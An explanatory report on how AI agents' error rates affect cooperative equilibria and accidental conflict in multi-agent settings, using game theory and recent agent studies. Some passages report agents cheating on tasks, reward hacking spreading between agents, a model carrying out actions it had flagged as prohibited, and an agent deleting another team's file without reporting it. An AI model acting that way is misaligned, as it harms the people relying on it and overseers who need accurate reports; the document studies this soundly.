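# How AI agents' error rates decide which cooperative equilibria survive, and how often accidental conflict follows

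## The problem and the game theory it needs

AI agents are programs, now mostly built around a large language model, that plan and act over many steps on somebody's behalf. In a multipolar deployment, many agents with different owners or goals act in one environment, and none is in charge of the rest. These agents can often do better by cooperating than by each taking what it can, and game theorists have worked out when self-interested parties will keep cooperating. The simplest results assume that everybody does what they meant to do and sees correctly what the others did. AI agents don't meet that assumption. Each has an error rate ε, the probability that its action in one decision differs from the one it intended, meaning only the one its own plan or policy picked out. Agents can also misread one another. The problem is to work out which cooperative arrangements stay stable once ε is above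 zero, and how often a mistake will start a conflict that none of the owners wanted.

### A shared service

Suppose several firms' agents send jobs to one server with limited capacity each round, and the firms have agreed on shares of that capacity. Each round, an agent either cooperates by keeping to its share or defects by sending more. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which five service agents, for image, text, video, code and voice, share a server with a compute budget of 20 trillion operations per second in each of five rounds. Requests that make sense for each agent separately can together overload the server.

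Suppose one agent now overuses the server by mistake, perhaps because it read last month's quota or resent a batch it wrongly thought had failed. The other agents see the excess requests in the log but not the reason for them. They can tolerate the overuse, which leaves them worse off this round and invites more if it was deliberate. They can also overuse in turn for a round or two, or drop the agreement altogether. If they retaliate and the first agent mistakes this for an unprovoked breach, it may retaliate too. The firms are then in an accidental conflict, meaning a run of retaliation or withheld cooperation that began with an error and that no agent intended.

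There is some evidence that language models respond to overuse of a shared resource by overusing it themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. According to the survey, when one agent starts to over-exploit a resource in such dilemmas, others often extract more too. The models tested are now old, and nothing suggests that the first over-exploitation was a mistake, so the result is much better evidence of how agents respond to a breach than of how often errors cause one.

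### Two games

With two agents, the simplest model of the shared service is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two agents both keep to their shares of the server, each gets 3. If one overuses it while the other complies, the one that overuses gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both overuse it, the server slows down and each gets 1. Overusing, or defecting, gives an agent more whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so a self-interested agent that plays only once defects.

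A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. It is strict if every agent would lose by such a change. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, and it is strict, since an agent that switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is better for both agents but isn't an equilibrium.

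A real service is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if overuse gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the others do. That seems plausible where failed requests use no resources and sending more requests wins an agent more slots. It's less plausible where every attempt uses a lot of resources. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) gives the example of monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers sharing one hospital wireless channel. Each device decides at every step whether to try for access, and each attempt uses battery or compute. A device does best to hold back when many others are trying. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) treats the same sort of choice as a version of the El Farol problem, in which a bar is worth visiting only when it isn't too full.

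Whether agents preserve a shared resource also depends on how scarce it is. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of four agents, all GPT, all Gemini or all Grok, that drew on a simulated energy reserve, and varied how fast the reserve renewed itself. All three model families preserved the reserve when its peak renewal rate at least matched demand, and overdrew it when it renewed more slowly. When the resource is abundant, an agent can take what it needs without depriving the others, so there is hardly a dilemma. The table above describes the scarce case.

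In some other cooperation problems, nobody is tempted to exploit a cooperator, and the danger is being the only one to cooperate. The standard model is the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | Other joins | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Play safe** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

Common technical standards often look like this. *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI companies that otherwise compete are working together on protocols that let their agents communicate. An agent that relies on a new protocol gains if its counterpart uses it too and wastes the effort if not, while the old interface works tolerably either way.

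The stag hunt has two strict equilibria, one in which both agents join and one in which both play safe. Playing safe always pays 4, while joining pays 5 if the other agent joins and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent thinks the other will join with probability $p$, joining pays $5p$ on average, so it beats playing safe only when $p$ is above 4/5. An agent that is 75% sure its partner will join should therefore play safe, even though both agents would do best by joining. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each agent joins with probability exactly 4/5. It isn't strict, because each agent is then indifferent between its two actions.

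When a game has several equilibria, agents can fail together even if none of them makes a mistake by its own standards. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. Without this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Each specialised model was following its own convention, so measuring each model's error rate separately would not have revealed the problem.

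Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than this report does. For them it covers any outcome, among agents whose aims partly differ, that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Mutual defection, with payoffs of 1, 1, counts, and so does mutual caution in the stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 4, even if no agent ever erred or retaliated. Accidental conflict is narrower. As on the shared server, it starts with an error and lasts for a number of rounds that can be counted.

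### Repeated play and grim trigger

The firms' agents meet every round, so an agent that overuses today can lose cooperation tomorrow. To compare streams of payoffs, game theorists use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next round is worth relative to the same payoff this round. A stream $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ is then worth $u_0 + \delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots$. δ can represent either patience or the probability that there will be another round. If it is the probability, the expected number of rounds is $1/(1-\delta)$, which is 2 at δ = 0.5 and 10 at δ = 0.9.

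The harshest simple way to sustain cooperation is grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. Suppose both agents follow it in the Prisoner's Dilemma and neither makes errors. An agent that complies gets 3 in every round, worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

An agent that defects gets 5 once. From then on the other agent defects, the best reply is to defect too, and each later round pays 1. That is worth

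$$5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Complying is at least as good when $3/(1-\delta) \ge 5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, or

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so grim trigger deters defection only if the agent gives future rounds enough weight for the later losses to outweigh the immediate gain. At δ = 0.9, complying is worth 30 and defecting 14. At δ = 0.4, complying is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67, so grim trigger no longer holds the agents to their shares. If δ is read as the probability that the interaction continues, agents that use the same service every few seconds for months should have a δ very close to 1. Two agents that meet on the open internet and will probably never meet again may well have a δ below one half.

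Even without errors, always defecting remains an equilibrium of the repeated game at every δ, because cooperating with a permanent defector only lowers an agent's payoff. The argument for cooperation also requires an open-ended future. If both agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so defecting in the round before loses them no future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Defection in experiments with a short fixed horizon, such as the five-round compute race, is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave with no end date in view, if the agents in the experiment know the horizon.

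Grim trigger relies on a threat, and subgame perfection tests whether an agent would carry it out. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after a particular history of play. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those reached only when a player deviates from its strategy.

Say an agent threatens to answer any overuse by flooding the server until the provider closes its own owner's account. If the threat deters everyone, the agent never has to act on it, and the arrangement can pass as a Nash equilibrium. It isn't subgame perfect, because once somebody has overused the server the agent would do better to back down. Grim trigger does pass when δ is at least 1/2. After a defection both agents defect forever, and neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. This matters a good deal once agents err, because errors lead play into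 exactly those histories that the plan was supposed to avoid. (Trembling-hand perfection, a stricter test, builds the mistakes into the definition.)

Grim trigger against grim trigger is not a strict equilibrium, though. As long as nobody errs, an agent could switch to unconditional cooperation, which never punishes defection, and still collect 3 every round.

The severity of the punishment also does not reduce payoffs in error-free play, because no one triggers it. But a single error does trigger it. At δ = 0.9, the rounds that follow are worth 30 to each agent if cooperation continues and 10 if both defect permanently. On the shared server, one misread quota would reduce the value of each firm's future rounds by two thirds.

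### Three questions about cooperation

People who ask whether cooperation "survives" errors may be asking any of these:

- *Does cooperation remain an equilibrium?* With errors counted, would some agent gain by changing its strategy alone? This is about incentives, and the payoffs, δ and the pattern of errors settle it.
- *Does cooperative behaviour last in practice?* In what share of rounds do the agents actually cooperate, how often does an error set off a conflict, and how long does the conflict go on?
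- *Does a population end up cooperating in the long run?* Owners replace and retune their agents and copy what seems to pay. Which strategies are common after many such changes?

The answers to these questions can easily differ. Suppose two grim-trigger agents with δ = 0.9 each defect by mistake in 1% of the rounds in which they mean to cooperate. Without errors, complying was worth 30 and defecting 14. Errors at this rate are far too rare to close that gap, so cooperation is still an equilibrium. But the probability that neither agent slips in a given round is $0.99^2 = 0.9801$, so the first slip comes, on average, in about round 50 ($1/0.0199 \approx 50.3$) if the interaction goes on that long. After that, the agents mean to defect forever. An analyst who checked only the incentives would call the arrangement stable, even though the agents would very likely be in a standing conflict a few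 hundred rounds later.

In the stag hunt, joining and playing safe are both strict equilibria, so checking whether a player would gain by switching alone can't show which one a population will reach in the long run.

Experiments with language models mostly measure behaviour. The 54% survival figure from GovSim describes what happened during play, but we can't tell from it whether the models that exhausted the lake were responding sensibly to one another or just playing badly. Agents can also be too cautious. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent had jobs to finish before a deadline and could send one to either of two services or wait. The groups left capacity idle even after sharing evidence that it had increased. A count of retaliations would miss this failure, though the owners still lose output.

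### Why the matter arises now

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of interacting advanced agents as still relatively rare. They argued for studying these groups anyway, partly because mistakes that are tolerable in one agent may compound in a network, and partly because they expected profit-seeking firms to deploy agents that might soon deplete the web services they share.

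By mid-2026 that had come partly true. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, prepared for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies rarely connect agents to one another by design. When they do, one agent usually hands a task to the next and only one is active at a time. Agents acting for different people may still run into each other through documents, calendars and codebases. Consumers' agents have also begun to use companies' customer services, and some agents deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet. So most of the contact seems to be incidental, closer to the shared server than to two agents negotiating a treaty.

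GitHub, the largest host of software code, shows how much incidental contact there can be. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) draws on GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in September 2026, up from 17% in March. They wrote 110 million that month, about six times as many as in March, counting only the agents GitHub could detect. If one draft in ten thousand had a fault, there would be 11,000 faulty drafts a month.

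GitHub has struggled to keep up. It began a plan in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 had concluded that it needed to prepare for thirty times its current scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. LeMagIT's *Face à la surcharge de l’IA agentique, GitHub accélère la réarchitecture* (2026) attributes the overload to agents' traffic. Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, reported that a new peak in August caused "capacity failures" and an outage. Such crowding supplies the limited resource and the many owners, but accidental conflict also requires agents that notice one another's overuse and respond to it.

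Developers know little about how their agents would respond. In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva point out that testing interactions requires agents from different laboratories, but most safety evaluations take place inside a single one. When they wrote, no framework required or even enabled laboratories to test their agents against each other's.

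## Measuring how often and in what way agents err

Anyone who needs a value for ε will probably have to measure it, and a log of what the agents did isn't enough to do so. If an agent whose share of the server is 10 jobs sends 14, the log entry is the same whether the agent miscounted, misread its quota or decided to take more.

### Telling an error from a choice

Suppose the true share is 10. Four numbers per decision are then enough to tell the main cases apart.

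| | Share the agent read | Jobs it planned | Jobs it sent | Jobs the other agent saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Execution error** | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| **Perception error about its own quota** | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| **Perception error by the other agent** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| **Deliberate rule-breaking** | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In an execution error, an agent's action differs from its plan. An agent that misreads its own quota acts as planned, so its overuse looks deliberate unless there is a record of what it read. If the other agent misreads a compliant request, neither has overused anything, but the two agents' histories of the game now differ and one of them may retaliate. Since ε covers only execution errors, these perception errors need a separate rate.

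Systematic bias becomes visible only over many decisions, when an agent repeats the same mistake in the same circumstances. For example, an agent might always read quotas in thousands as quotas in hundreds. Averaging these mistakes into the error rate ε would wrongly suggest that the agent might read the next such quota correctly.

The planned action is the hardest of the four to record. An analyst can take it from the reasoning the agent writes before acting, though that text may not match what produced the action. The analyst can also rerun the same decision many times and treat the most frequent action as the intended one, but this method counts consistent bias as intention and deliberate randomising as error.

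The software around an agent can also err. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), language models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by replying in free text. If the software couldn't interpret a reply after three attempts, it entered a defection. The study set a tolerance of 2% for such entries, but its published tables omit the actual rate for most of the models. The opponent saw an ordinary defection, so within the game, this was an execution error that always produced a defection.

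Deliberate rule-breaking can be much more common than any plausible rate of slips. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a share of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

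Cheating responds to circumstances in a way that slips don't, so it belongs in the description of the agent's strategy, and entering 62.8% as ε would be a mistake. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. Agents may also recognise the rule they are breaking. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in a cybersecurity exercise and then carried them out.

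An agent's intention is sometimes unclear. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Perhaps the agent never checked who was using the file. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, but this doesn't establish what the agent intended. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counts these actions may miss some.

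### From single steps to whole tasks

One round of the shared-server game may take an agent many steps, such as reading the quota, checking the queue and formatting the request. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the agent gets through $k$ steps without an error with probability $(1-\epsilon)^k$. The probability of at least one error is therefore

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

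| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01%** | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| **0.1%** | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| **1%** | 9.6% | 63.4% | above 99.9% |

So it matters a lot what counts as one decision. An agent that errs in 0.1% of steps and needs 20 steps per round has an error rate of about 2% per round, and the per-round rate is the one that goes into the game. The formula also works backwards. An agent that completes 90% of its 100-step tasks without an error has a per-step rate of $1-0.9^{1/100}$, or about 0.1%. (This assumes that any error spoils the task. If the agent catches and repairs some of its errors, the true per-step rate is higher.)

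Low rates take a lot of testing. If the true rate is ε, then $m$ independent trials all come out clean with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. The 95% upper bound is the value of ε at which this probability is only 5%:

$$(1-\epsilon)^m = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \epsilon \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

After 300 trials without an error, an analyst can say only that the error rate ε is probably below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free trials, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. This is affordable for simple games. Han and colleagues paid $3.68 for 40,000 decisions by GPT-5.4 Nano and $67 for the same number by Grok 4.20. Testing agents that spend hours on each task would cost far more.

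The trials also have to be independent, and rounds of the same game usually aren't. Thirty games of ten rounds contain 300 decisions, but if an early error changes everything after it, it is safer to count them as 30 trials. Observing no errors would then show only that fewer than about 10% of games contain one.

When some errors do occur, putting the observed rate into $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$ gives an answer that is slightly too low on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimator for the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, and exchanging successes for errors gives the one needed here. With $E$ errors in $N$ independent runs, the estimated probability of at least one error in $k$ runs is

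$$1-\binom{N-E}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

For 2 errors in 20 runs and $k=5$ this gives 45%, while the simple formula with ε = 10% gives 41%.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Until recently, most evaluations of agents couldn't have provided these numbers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, notes that many papers report a success rate from a single run. Evaluations with repeated runs now commonly use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as success on every run.

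An agent's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent, built on GLM-5.1, five times on 32 scenarios. The overall quality score barely changed, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. But the agent passed only 15 scenarios in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16.

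*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, shows that an agent's failures can be concentrated in particular tasks. On 48 tasks in one category, an agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on all three attempts at 15 tasks (31.2%), on one or two attempts at 11, and on none at 22. It therefore solved 54.2% of the tasks at least once. If every task had had the same success rate $p$, then $p^3 = 0.312$ would give $p \approx 0.68$, and the agent should have solved about 97% of the tasks at least once. In another category, it failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks.

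Most of these failures look systematic. Only the 11 mixed tasks contain anything like a slip, and even on those the agent may just have been near the limit of its ability. A benchmark's failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of ε.

Because of this unevenness, the step-to-task formula can overstate the share of tasks that contain an error. Suppose ε averages 1%, but is 2% in half of all situations and zero in the other half. If a 100-step task stays in one kind of situation throughout, the chance of at least one error is 87% in the bad kind and zero in the good kind, or 43% overall. The formula with ε = 1% gives 63%. Uneven error rates therefore concentrate errors in fewer tasks, and an agent that errs once on the shared server is more likely to err again than its average rate suggests.

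*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether an agent reaches the same outcome, takes similar actions and uses similar resources from run to run. The other firms on the server can see the requests an agent sent but not whether it finished its owner's job, so an agent with perfect outcomes and erratic resource use may look to them like an unreliable partner.

### Variation in strategic games

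Repeated games come closer to measuring the quantity we need, though telling noise from strategy is still hard. Lore and Heydari (2026) had models of 7 to 9 billion parameters play 100 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in each of six social contexts for *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*. They averaged cooperation across games in each round, fitted a smooth curve through the ten averages and measured how far the averages typically lay from it. In the neutral context, without messages between the agents, this typical distance was 0.37 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.05 for Falcon 3 7B.

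This measures how much average behaviour changes from round to round, so independent errors should mostly cancel out. With 100 independent games, chance moves a round's average by at most about $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$. Falcon's figure is within that range. Qwen's is far outside it, so its agents were switching between cooperation and defection at the same points in many different games, which independent errors can't cause, however frequent they are.

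Wording can shift behaviour more than any of this. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above in ten-round games, with 30 runs per condition. It gave each agent the same strategic persona in three formats. An earlier version of the study, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), describes these as a prose paragraph, a descriptive bullet list and a table. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the paragraph and in 23.0% with the bullet list.

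| Largest shift in cooperation (percentage points) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persona format** | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| **Framing of the game** | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| **Format of the memory of past rounds** | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Memory format mattered less than persona format, and its effect was statistically significant only for GPT-5.2. Gemini's shift was larger, at 13.8 points, but could be due to chance because 30 runs leave a wide margin of error.

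As far as anyone can tell, the formatting changed what the agents meant to do, and they did it, so none of these shifts is an execution error. A value of ε therefore applies only to one model with one prompt. If an owner reformats the persona, the strategy may change too, and the analyst has to start again.

Tests against scripted opponents can also give a misleading picture of how agents behave with each other. When GPT-5.2 played four fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates, the change from paragraph to bullet list shifted cooperation by 27 points on average. Against another GPT-5.2 agent, the shift was 75 points, presumably because each agent's reaction amplified the other's. Ye and colleagues found that the shift was larger between agents for three of the four models and slightly smaller for DeepSeek.

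### Do agents err less when errors cost more?

People usually take more care when a mistake would have worse consequences. Proper equilibrium, a stricter form of trembling-hand perfection, similarly assumes that agents make mistakes far less often when the loss in payoff is larger. If AI agents don't behave that way, there is much less reason to apply the concept to them.

Han and colleagues ran the largest relevant experiment. They multiplied all the payoffs in one Prisoner's Dilemma by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. The payoffs were penalties that each agent had to minimise. At scale 1, each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other agent received 10. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the incentives, so in theory behaviour should not change either. Each of five models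 played against itself, in five languages and with every pairing of "cooperative" and "selfish" personas. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 ten-round games and 200,000 decisions.

The researchers also compared each agent's play with four simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (copy the other agent's last action) and win-stay, lose-shift (repeat an action that scored well and otherwise switch). For each game, they counted the rounds in which the agent departed from the rule that best fitted its play. This count is the study's closest measure to an error rate.

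| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Rounds off the nearest rule, scale 0.01 | Rounds off the nearest rule, scale 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37.1% | 45.2% | 1.70 | 2.02 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 43.8% | 68.0% | 2.02 | 2.19 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68.2% | 87.2% | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 39.9% | 49.4% | 0.27 | 1.14 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27.4% | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.37 |

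Cooperation changed with payoff scale in all five models, by more than chance would explain. Grok changed most. Its overall cooperation rate rose from 27.4% at the smallest scale to 91.0% at scale 2, then fell to 65.4% at scale 100. In English, its rate was 14% at the smallest scale and 100% at the largest. The models often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 percentage points. Most of the large changes happened at small scales, where the payoffs included fractions, so the way the numbers are written may matter more than the size of the stakes.

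As the stakes rose, Claude, Gemini and Qwen departed from the nearest rule more often, Grok did so less often, and GPT showed no clear trend. In one standard model of noisy choice, the odds of a slip fall exponentially with the payoff it loses. An agent that slipped in 20% of rounds at scale 1, which is odds of 1 to 4, would have odds of 1 to $4^{10}$ at scale 10, or about one in a million. No model's error rate fell nearly that steeply, even though the stakes grew 100,000-fold.

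This result calls for caution because a departure from the nearest of four rules is an error only if the agent was trying to follow that rule, and most agents probably weren't. Of the games that the researchers' classifier labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% matched none of the four rules exactly, as did 97.1% of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift. Random play would also produce a low count. An agent that tossed a coin every round would differ from the nearer of always cooperating and always defecting in only 3.8 of 10 rounds on average, and from the nearest of all four rules in even fewer. Claude's 2 rounds out of 10 is more than half of that 3.8-round average.

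The agents also didn't reliably do what their instructions seemed to ask. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona than under the cooperative one. Claude and Gemini reversed this pattern at larger scales, but Qwen and Grok showed it at every scale. Averaged over scales, Qwen cooperated in 7.2% of rounds as a cooperative agent and 79.8% as a selfish one. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, and Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Grok may have read "cooperative" as cooperating with the interrogators. If so, this is a systematic perception error, and more careful play at high stakes wouldn't remove it.

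In all five models, an agent's next action depended more on its own last action than on its partner's. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. The theory of errors in repeated games mostly assumes agents that respond to each other, so this result deserves as much attention as the one about stakes. However, all five models are small or older, and the game had a known length of ten rounds. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller version of the study with three scales and three models, had already found that cooperation varied with stakes.

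The experiment also doesn't quite test proper equilibrium, which concerns how different mistakes in the same game compare. Multiplying every payoff by 10 makes the loss from every mistake ten times as large, so the relative losses stay the same. In the stag hunt, an agent that plays safe while its partner joins loses 1 (it gets 4 instead of 5), and an agent that joins while its partner plays safe loses 4. A direct test would count both mistakes under one prompt and check whether the second is much rarer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include the severity of errors as well as their frequency, both of which this test needs.

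### When several agents make the same mistake

So far ε has described one agent at a time. But many owners use the same few models, so their agents' errors may coincide. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

Different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single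 model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, whereas the typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is old by now, but if more accurate models agree more in their errors, newer ones may well be no more independent.

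Repeated runs of one model can be used to estimate how correlated its copies' errors are, because two runs of the same agent on the same task are in effect two copies facing the same situation. In the *DMAIC-Bench* results above, GLM-5.3-Flash failed 22 tasks in all three runs and had mixed results on 11. If one run fails, another run on the same task fails with a probability of 86% to 88%, compared with an overall failure rate of 53% to 61%. The ranges depend on whether the mixed tasks had one failure or two. The correlation between the failures of two runs is therefore about 0.7.

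With ε = 1% and independent errors, two agents err in the same round with probability $0.01^2$, or once in 10,000 rounds. With a correlation of 0.7 the probability is

$$0.01^2 + 0.7 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.007,$$

or about once in 140 rounds, which changes the stability calculation for larger groups considerably. The true figure for rare slips may be much lower, since the 0.7 comes from hard tasks that the agent often failed for lack of ability. Two copies on the shared server also read different inputs most of the time. They would be most likely to err together when the input is common to both, for example if the provider changes the format of its quota page and every copy misreads it on the same morning.

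## First test: errors that become vanishingly rare

An analyst can rule out some arrangements before measuring any error rate. The analyst assumes that every agent makes every possible mistake with some small probability, checks whether anyone would then want to change strategy, and repeats the check as the probability shrinks towards zero. If an arrangement fails no matter how small the probability gets, it works only when mistakes never happen, so making the agents more reliable won't fix it.

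### Trembling-hand perfection

The economist Reinhard Selten devised this test to replace an earlier one of his own. He had used the word "perfect" for what game theorists now call subgame perfection. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, admitted that this had been "premature", because the older definition still allowed odd behaviour in some parts of a game that the players don't expect to reach. The new definition, which van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out formally, has three steps:

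1. Give every action a positive probability. At each decision, an agent follows its plan with probability $1-\epsilon$. With probability ε it has a lapse and picks an action at random. If the plan takes action $c$ with probability $s(c)$, and a lapse leads to $c$ with probability $\sigma(c) > 0$, the agent takes $c$ with probability $(1-\epsilon)\,s(c) + \epsilon\,\sigma(c)$.
2. Find the equilibria of this perturbed game. These are sets of plans from which no agent gains by changing its own alone, given that everyone has lapses.
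3. Let ε go to zero. Any set of plans that these equilibria approach is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game.

(A lapse can hit on the planned action by luck, so the error rate in the earlier sense is slightly below this ε. The difference doesn't matter in the limit.)

Selten assumed that lapses are independent across decisions and agents, and that an agent is equally likely to lapse whatever it meant to do. He left the pattern σ open, and an equilibrium passes if it survives *some* pattern of vanishing mistakes, even one chosen to favor it. Every finite game has at least one such trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Game theorists have also defined a stricter test that requires an equilibrium to survive every pattern, but some games have no equilibrium that passes it.

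*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small game that illustrates the test. We can read it as two agents that each hold a copy of the same file. Storage is free, and both agents lose out only if both copies disappear.

| | Other keeps its copy | Other deletes its copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delete** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without randomising, the game has three equilibria: both agents keep their copies, or either one deletes while the other keeps. Suppose the row agent deletes and relies on its partner's copy. If the partner deletes by mistake with probability ε = 0.01, the row agent's expected payoff is 0.99 from deleting and 1 from keeping. The gap shrinks with ε, but keeping is better at any error rate above zero. The same is true for the other agent in the mirror-image case. Only the equilibrium in which both keep their copies passes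 the test, because keeping gives a payoff of 1 whatever the partner does.

Deleting is a weakly dominated action here, which means some other action never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. Garrido-Merchán argues that an agent will drift away from equilibria like these if it explores at random while it learns, or if its hardware sometimes executes the wrong action. That seems right for an agent that keeps learning from its payoffs, though the drift might take a while. At ε = 0.01, there is about a 5% chance that the partner never loses its copy in 300 rounds. A language model with fixed weights and no memory of past losses wouldn't drift at all.

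Selten's first step also needs a finite list of actions. An agent that can bid any price can't give each possible price a positive probability, because there are too many. In *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by working with sets of actions instead of single actions. Their definition agrees with Selten's whenever the list is finite.

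### Which equilibria pass

Every strict equilibrium passes this test, because each agent would lose some definite amount by switching, and sufficiently rare errors change expected payoffs by less than that amount. In the stag hunt, joining is the better reply only when the partner joins with probability above 4/5, so mutual joining and mutual caution both survive rare errors. Mutual defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma passes for the same reason.

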